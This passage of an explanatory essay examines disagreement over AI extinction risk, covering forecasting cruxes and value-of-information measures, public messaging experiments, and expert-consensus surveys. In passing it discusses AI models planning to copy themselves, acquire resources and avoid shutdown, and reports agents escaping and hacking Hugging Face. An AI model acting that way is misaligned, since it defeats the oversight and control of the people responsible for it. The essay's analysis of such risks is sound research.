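| If it doesn't happen | 0.03% | 12% | 12.0 |

If the model copies itself, both people become more worried and the gap between them grows by more than half. The gap narrows only if the model doesn't copy itself.

Calculating the expected gap requires a single probability for the event, but the two people disagree about that too. Rosenberg and colleagues combine such probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3, which gives a probability of about 21%. The expected gap is then 0.21 × 31.3 + 0.79 × 12.0, or about 16 points, so learning the answer should close roughly a fifth of the disagreement.

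Neither the sceptic nor the worried person expects to be the one who changes their mind. The sceptic expects the future gap between them to average 13.9 points, because he thinks nothing will happen and the worried person will grow less concerned. The worried person expects it to average 19.7 points, almost unchanged from the current gap.

Because percentage points hide the size of the sceptic's possible sevenfold rise, Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure. If *p* is a person's estimate today, *c* is the chance they give the event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are their estimates if it does or doesn't happen, then

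value of information = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

where D(*a*, *p*) = *a* × log(*a* / *p*) + (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*)).

D measures how far a new estimate is from the old one. The researchers then divide the result by the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer revealed whether the catastrophe happens. In the invented example, the event scores about 13% of the maximum for the sceptic and 6% for the worried person, so by this measure it matters more to the sceptic.

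### The best real crux

The question that most reduced disagreement between the real participants was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant.

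In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the worried participant put it at 22.9%. The worried participant would move to 30.5% if the answer were yes and to 19.4% if it were no, while the sceptic would barely move either way. The researchers expected the answer to close 5.35% of the gap on their logarithmic scale. Averaging the gaps in percentage points, as in the invented example, gives a reduction of about 4.5%, or one point out of nearly 23.

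As in the example, most of the expected agreement comes from the event not happening. The median sceptic gave the event only a 1% chance, though it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. Some worried participants would even find the event reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

The question stays open until 31 December 2030 unless an evaluator finds all three abilities sooner. A "no" would do most to close the gap, but it can't come before that date. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 bears on only part of the question and doesn't settle it.

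Many popular topics, such as faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and AI-written academic articles, were useless as cruxes because they would not have changed the median estimate in either group. For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6% if three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, but most of the sceptics wouldn't change theirs at all. Since the worried group saw only a 20% chance of the researchers doing so, the question was expected to widen the typical gap by about 10%.

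It would be inconsistent for a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% to expect to be persuaded that it is much higher. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, her estimate today would already have to be above 0.1%. This limits how much any crux, however good, can be expected to shift her estimate.

These scores may be unreliable. The researchers asked one question twice, about two AI disasters with rising death tolls or damage. Worried participants' median p(doom) after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but 17% when they had an hour, which was lower than where they had started. They also hadn't expected new AI policies to change their minds much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI. People seem to be fairly poor at predicting what would persuade them, which is a reason for caution when a sceptic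 names a crux in conversation.

### One crux that came early

Another question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematics problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis was one of those, so the November 2026 proof should count if a panel agrees that the AI supplied the key pieces.

In 2023 the median sceptic had given such a proof a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%, so the sceptics were less surprised. Neither group expected it to change their p(doom) much. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% after such a proof and 0.10% without one, and the worried group's would be 20% after it and about 24% without. These were ten-minute answers, but they suggest that telling this kind of sceptic about the proof won't make them much more afraid of AI.

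### How have the forecasts fared?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
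| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, the experts had given the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had. That is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but not a very strong one, because all four results came from the same burst of improvement in language models.

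Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, though individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

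The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term fears, though it had hoped that accuracy would show whose fears to trust. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

People can forecast better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a separate survey were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI scored 40.7%. The main exception was a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasters were looking less far ahead and had already seen several years of fast progress.

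AI may soon compete with superforecasters. One of the 2023 cruxes was whether an AI would out-predict a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The sceptics gave this a 19% chance and the worried group 33%. The institute has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the comparison uses human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the old human baseline is a real weakness. In any case, the median sceptic said that losing to an AI wouldn't change their p(doom).

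It would be more useful to know whether being wrong about AI progress has made the superforecasters more worried. The accuracy study can't show this, because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 collaboration recorded the later views of nine of them, but it ended two years before the olympiad result. The institute still surveys superforecasters. In February 2026 it published a survey that asked when AI would beat their benchmark, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The crux that the sceptics rated most informative was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament will put the risk at 5% or more in 2030.

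## Is it better to talk about extinction or about nearer harms?

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects argued about extinction because the organisers wanted to study it. Campaigners can choose their subject, and they disagree about whether extinction is a good choice.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talking about extinction is a bad way to reach the public. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public involved in AI policy. The paper argues that politicians respond to issues voters rank highly, that voters rank AI low, and that years of well-publicised warnings about extinction haven't changed this. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement on extinction risk and after that year's international AI summit at Bletchley Park. They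 rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues would therefore campaign about jobs and children, and use the public pressure to win laws on testing, audits and liability that also guard against catastrophe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants to tell people directly about the main danger. MIRI (2024) aims to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and believes nothing less will save humanity. It also observes that policymakers mostly work by compromise. Someone who holds both views has little reason to campaign about chatbots and children, because the likely result is a compromise on that issue rather than a worldwide halt. Retraining workers would do nothing about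 superintelligence, but a halt would also slow the loss of jobs to AI.

Talking directly about extinction makes a group look less respectable, which MIRI accepts. "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not," a member of its communications staff writes in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. ControlAI is about as direct with lawmakers, and more than 100 of them have signed its statement. Campaigners who think AI threatens jobs can truthfully say so, but if extinction is their real reason for campaigning, listeners may feel tricked when they find out.

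Plain speaking doesn't guarantee agreement. Comments under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* include praise for its straightforwardness and a complaint that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has no good record of predicting how AI will progress.

### Best and worst out of four

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

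They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a polling method in which people pick only the best and worst items from a short list. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the 18 messages at random. That makes 60 showings per person, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,543 times. A simple way to score a message is

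score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

As a hypothetical example, a message that people picked as best 900 times and as worst 500 times would score (900 − 500) / 3,543, or about 0.11. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The method forces people to choose between messages, which is useful because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give many of them high marks.

Jobs did best, and children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

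### What a ranking can't show

Each MaxDiff question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero. Some must score above zero and others below, whether all of the messages would get people to contact their representative or none would. Suppose the best jobs message would get 12% of readers to sign a petition. An extinction message could repeatedly lose to it whether it would get 10% of them to sign or nobody at all.

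The test didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and nobody signed anything. Participants were guessing what would move them to act. People aren't very good at such guesses, as the forecasters showed when they tried to predict what would change their minds.

Seismic's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the guesses about jobs. People cared a lot about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people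 in the United States, Germany and Italy, ask why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising political issue even though many people expect it to transform work.

The messages were also about equally long, which makes the comparison of wording fair but puts the extinction message at a disadvantage. Everyone knows what losing a job means, but the usual case for AI risk has four steps, and a short message has room only for the conclusion. The result therefore applies more to slogans than to articles or conversations.

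Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to zero. Other sentences about extinction might have done better than the three Seismic chose, although jobs and children beat the other themes in every style the researchers tried.

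### Why would people turn away from extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when reminded. They underestimate exponential growth, so stories of AI rapidly improving itself seem unrealistic to them. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, which nobody can do with an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

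The study's own results count against the idea that messages about extinction do badly because they remind people of death. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but that theme did better than inequality, which doesn't. Children were one of the most successful themes, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenage suicide when discussing it. Trouble understanding exponential growth may explain why people think AI will be slow to become dangerous, but it should also make them complacent about their jobs.

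The third explanation fits best, since jobs and children are close to most people's lives. An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although no such war had happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of them remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to disprove if a film about the end of civilisation counts as close to people's lives.

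Disbelief would be a simpler explanation than psychological defence. The paper itself cites polls in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe from AI unlikely, and people who don't expect a catastrophe have no need to defend themselves against hearing about it. Listeners who are avoiding a frightening subject might respond to a gentler one, but those who don't believe the claim need evidence.

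But disbelief can't fully explain why so few voters prioritise AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all those polled put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference.

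Convincing more people that extinction is likely might therefore do little by itself to make AI an election issue. Talking about jobs has the same problem. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment, but the public still ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Most people also already think AI is bad news in general. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a survey in which 71% of American voters called AI "concerning" or "a big threat".

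### Later tests

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports a test that comes closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised experiment on 3,467 British adults who read about different harms from AI. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

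This index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers the whole study and doesn't show which text led people to sign. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab had promised to test how each harm affected intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

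Jobs did much worse in Britain than in Seismic's American test, where the environment wasn't an option. Extinction came last in both, even though the British participants spent time reading about the harms while the Americans chose between short messages. This agreement between the two studies is the best evidence for Seismic's side of the dispute.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British study. This may partly explain why extinction did badly there, since a data centre that raises electricity bills gives people someone to be angry with now. However, the people who got angry may already have been inclined to act.

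The essay's other evidence is weaker. It contrasts a protest of about 300 people in London, the largest yet by the campaign group PauseAI, with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Marching takes much more effort than signing, and a town has the power to refuse a building permit but not to stop superintelligence. The essay also says that a Seismic survey found concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite Seismic's survey among others, say this concern has held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different survey questions, and neither shows that talking about extinction made concern fall.

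Companies promoting AI seem to face a similar choice between modest and dramatic claims. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a study by the consultancy Teneo of how to win people over to AI, included a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults. A promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service was more persuasive than grander visions of how AI might transform society. People apparently prefer practical claims about both AI's benefits and its harms, though this doesn't make those claims any truer.

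### Averages and audiences

A message that does worse on average may still work for some listeners. In Seismic's test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though few of them were probably worried about their own jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used their five-country survey to identify groups who worry about AI and often take part in politics. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI enthusiastically but are twice as likely as average to say it could soon do almost everything in their job. Another, the "World Guardians", feel fairly safe at work and worry more about war, climate change and future generations. The same message probably isn't best for both. The World Guardians already think about dangers to society as a whole, so a warning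 about catastrophe may put them off less than it does other people, but the MaxDiff results for this group aren't reported separately.

### Fear, hope and a mixture

Campaigners who talk about catastrophe still have to decide how frightening to be. Johanna studied this for her master's dissertation at Oxford by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

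| What she measured | What happened |
|---|---|
| How high people thought the risk was | Fear raised it most, then the mixture, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it; hope came out highest, but the differences between the articles could be chance |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear raised it most |
| Plans to read or talk more about the risks | Fear and hope both raised them slightly |

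On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of those who read the fear article gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

The fear article changed how readers saw the risk even though they found it less credible than the other articles. Johanna's analysis suggests that this lower credibility limited the effect. Someone who only wants to raise alarm once might accept that, but losing credibility matters more to a teacher or an organisation that wants the same people to listen again.

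The hope article seems to raise support for regulation partly by persuading readers that regulation would work. The same approach might help with the voters in Jain's poll who expect extinction but don't treat AI as an important issue, if they think nothing can be done about it.

Someone from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that Johanna used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles may have caused the results. One almost unavoidable difference is that an article about promising safety work gives readers reasons to think the danger is smaller, so they may lower their estimates for those reasons and not because they feel hopeful. Johanna asked people how they felt after reading, but she couldn't randomly assign their feelings, and people who already believe a warning are more likely to be frightened by it. She also says she tested too many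 things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics, including Richards and colleagues and Lennard, object that persuasive extinction messages might draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Koçak and colleagues report that a guest on the Lex Fridman podcast made the same objection.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about existential risk makes individuals less concerned about the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

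The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Participants remained much more worried about present harms throughout. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate about AI shouldn't be "either-or".

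The study partly supports both sides of the dispute over directness. Headlines about catastrophe do raise concern about it, which is what MIRI needs, but people still care more about present harms, as Seismic says. Campaigners also have one less reason to avoid the subject of extinction, because mentioning it won't normally make an audience indifferent to discrimination.

A survey of individual concern can't test other versions of the charge. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so attention to superintelligence may leave less for facial recognition, even if everyone involved worries about both. The same may be true of research money. Lennard's charge is partly about what executives gain by changing the subject, and they could gain it by distracting journalists or regulators without changing public opinion. An experiment with a few headlines also can't show the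 effect of years of coverage. The finding covers only whether talk of extinction reduces concern about nearer harms, so it doesn't settle whether a campaign about jobs would draw attention away from extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished an effect on individual opinion from one on the coalitions that influence policy, and said he hadn't seen much sign of the second either. He thinks campaigners on catastrophe and campaigners on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, despite being reluctant to cooperate.

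*One year of PauseAI UK* describes a small example of cooperation, a London march in February 2026 that the group organised jointly with others. The marchers called for binding citizens' assemblies on AI and a global pause in research on the most advanced systems, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). The march shows that supporters of the two causes can ask for both at once, though the causes may still compete for politicians' time.

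### Starting near and moving outwards

Campaigners could also talk about both, beginning with the harms people already care about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this after two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The script that worked best began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, moved on to the agents that hacked Hugging Face and then to catastrophe, and ended with specific regulations.

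The first version of the script relied on warnings from AI executives and didn't make catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives. The second did much better, but Engagious had made several changes at once. It added the hacking incident, admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious also doesn't report how many people took part, and every script began with present harms, so the tests can't show that this works better than beginning with extinction.

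In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies, which included government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to convince anyone about extinction. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, which wasn't one of the six, and it is hard to see why anyone would support a halt only to protect jobs and privacy.

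Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether laws against nearer harms can lead to protection against catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl whose Instagram feed had shown her harmful content, helped produce a broad law on online platforms, which the government later extended to AI chatbots. The essay calls the idea that such laws would also help with the most advanced AI its least proven claim. A rule about what a chatbot may say to a child doesn't limit what a company may build, though the inspectors and reporting systems that enforce it might be useful for other purposes. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots, leaving the public satisfied.

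One reader commented under *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that fears of extinction are "massively overblown". The reader said they would never join a movement devoted only to those fears, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A campaign about jobs and children could recruit this person. Nobody has tested whether such recruits stay when the campaign turns to superintelligence.

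## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Campaigners have to decide who should give the warning, because most people will never check the case for AI risk step by step and have to rely partly on someone else's judgement. That is why García Martínez shows lawmakers the names on the 2023 extinction statement before she gives her own opinion. But AI researchers disagree about the danger, and some of the best-known people giving warnings run companies that sell AI.

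### What the climate evidence shows

Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts accept a claim. The most studied example is the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *The gateway (mis)belief model* sets out the theory behind it, which is that people underestimate how much scientists agree, and that correcting this mistake makes them believe the claim more and worry more about the problem, which in turn makes them more willing to support public action.

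*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tried the message on 10,527 people. The table gives the message's effects in standard deviations, compared with a control message.

| What changed | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Own beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
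| Worry | 0.05 (may be zero) |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

The effect of 0.47 on people's estimates of expert agreement would move an average person past about 18 in every hundred others, and the effect of 0.10 on their own attitudes would move them past about four. Earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found similar effects of 0.56 on estimates of agreement and 0.09 to 0.12 on attitudes. A second version of the message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider the situation a crisis, worked no better. Most participants were city dwellers with degrees, so other people may respond differently.

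The dispute is about whether the large effect on people's estimates of scientific agreement matters. Someone who reads "97%" and then puts agreement at 97% may only be repeating the number, and people's own beliefs moved at most about a fifth as much. Defenders of the method can answer that the message costs almost nothing to send to millions of people, and that the theory predicts only an indirect effect on support for action. But if that effect depends on such a small change in belief, it is bound to be tiny.

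Researchers also disagree about whether conservatives resent the message and hold their views more firmly, which psychologists call reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) examined this by pooling 20 experiments with 19,200 participants, and found a small positive effect on climate attitudes overall. In the 27-country test, right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, presumably because they had started lower. That result does not cover their own beliefs about climate change.

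Landrum and Slater report another objection, that a percentage leaves out how scientists came to agree. This matters more for AI than for climate change. The 97% figure for climate scientists rests on decades of measurements, whereas a survey of AI researchers collects their guesses about machines that don't exist yet.

### A list of names without a percentage

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, is the nearest thing to a consensus message about AI. The organisation says it wants to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who take the most severe risks seriously. The list of signatories shows that many experts are worried, but not what share of experts are. It also mixes scientific and corporate authority. The list labels Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman of OpenAI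 an "Other Notable Figure", although all three run AI companies.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults a few days after the statement came out. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In their daily lives, 68% worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all, compared with 71% in April, before the statement. The pollsters didn't vary what people knew about the signatories, so the poll can't show whether the names persuaded anyone. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also by Rethink Priorities, reports that many of those who disagreed said other threats were more imminent, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. More signatures would do little to persuade the first group, who could accept everything the experts say about AI and still consider climate change or war more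 urgent.

The June poll also asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. In April, when people chose from a set of verbal answers, 66% called extinction "not at all likely". The format of the question evidently affects the answers a great deal, which complicates any appeal to experts. Hearing that researchers put the risk at 5% may alarm someone who has just said "not at all likely" but relieve someone who has just said 15%. The expert-opinion text in the AI Impacts poll probably relieved some readers in this way.

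### Where the 5% comes from

The figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in full in 2025. They worded the question in several ways and gave three of the versions to different random groups.

| What researchers gave a probability for | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |
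| AI causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same because people can't control AI | 10% | 51% |

Researchers gave the last event a higher median probability than the second, even though it is a special case of the second and so can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The figures are better evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously than that the chance is 5%.

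Surveys of AI researchers can support quite different consensus messages. A campaigner could truthfully say that 58% of AI researchers saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A sceptic could reply that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 55% blamed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research. Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from Hinton and under 0.01% from LeCun.

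Telling people about this division could backfire on a campaigner. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read a message reporting relatively low scientific agreement on climate change lowered their average estimate of that agreement from 79% to 67%. A message reporting high agreement raised estimates by about as much. In the 2023 survey, the safety policy claim with the most agreement was a modest one, with 70% saying that society should give AI safety research more priority.

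Critics say the survey made existential risk look more prominent among researchers than it is. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for probabilities hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with the usual case for AI risk.

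The two surveys' findings are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, just as voters can expect a catastrophe without ranking AI among their top issues. People on both sides wrongly use one figure as a substitute for the other.

In *FAQ*, Grace defends her survey against the charge that worried researchers were more likely to answer. The invitation didn't mention risk, nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, and people who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. She also says that 15% of the people she contacted took part, compared with 4% for O'Donovan's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who opened the questionnaire, and the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. Grace concedes that respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal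 extinction.

In a newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid.

In the same survey, the institute asked about a more promising subject for consensus messaging, a smaller disaster in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the median member of the public gave it 35%. Consensus messages about climate change work by correcting an underestimate, and the public does seem less worried about this smaller disaster than experts and superforecasters, who disagree with each other about extinction.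 A message about it would give people little information about extinction, but it would be easier to defend.

### Warnings from people who sell AI

Some commentators think company heads' warnings about AI serve the companies' own interests. The technology columnist Brian Merchant argued in 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helps an executive like Sam Altman market his product because it makes AI sound so powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes him and another writer, Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected that the warnings were linked to executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say when lawmakers wrote the rules.

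The opposite argument is that people seldom speak against their own interests without good reason, so a warning about one's own product is more credible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* comes close to this argument when it says that experts' estimates, "including those who developed the AI systems creating these risks", deserve serious attention. Hinton fits the argument better than Altman because he left Google to speak freely about the danger.

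Whether a warning goes against a company's interest depends on what the company loses by giving it. A company that says AI could one day overpower humanity is also telling investors that its product will be extraordinarily powerful, whereas a company that withholds a finished product loses sales. This can affect how far a warning changes someone's mind. Owen, the lift engineer in the earlier examples, gives an AI company only a one-in-five chance of being honest, so its frightening report raised his estimate of the risk from 5% to just 5.5%.

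Suppose the company holds back a new model instead. Owen thinks an honest company would do this 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, and that a dishonest one would do it 10% of the time either way. He should then expect the company to hold back the model 20% of the time if the danger is real (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%) and 12% of the time if it isn't (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, which raises his estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 8%. He trusts the company no more than before, but holding back a model is better evidence than a statement because it costs the company more.

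In the 2026 expert survey, some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. A suspicious reader could say that withholding a model is also good publicity. If Owen thought a dishonest company would withhold a model half the time, his estimate would rise only to about 6%.

How the public reads such warnings is less clear. In April 2026 Meijuan Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults mock social media posts about AI risks, randomly attributing each post to one of six sources, including scientists and AI companies. Zhang released the raw data, including credibility ratings, as *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), but the release doesn't include results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could miss a modest difference between scientists and companies. It also wasn't designed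 to separate a warning that costs a company money from one that might help it.

A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, so messages about AI may have even smaller effects than the small ones found for climate messages.

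### When the messenger seems to belong to the other party

Unease about AI currently crosses party lines in the United States, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. That may not last. Donald Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", prominent Democrats have criticised bias in AI systems, and AI companies and their executives are giving more money to political campaigns.

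DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how perceived political bias affects a persuader's credibility. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans discuss economics with ChatGPT. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of messages.

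The researchers first randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One saw no warning. Another read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning as the third, with details of Altman's links to that party and a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter party warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings cut the persuasive effect by 23% and 28% (plausible range for the stronger warning: 16% to 40%). The share who completely abandoned their belief fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning about bias made almost no difference, so people seem to have objected much more to a persuader from the other side than to a fallible one.

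Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. The warning worked on both Democrats and Republicans, with no clear difference between them. It also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Even with the warning, nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

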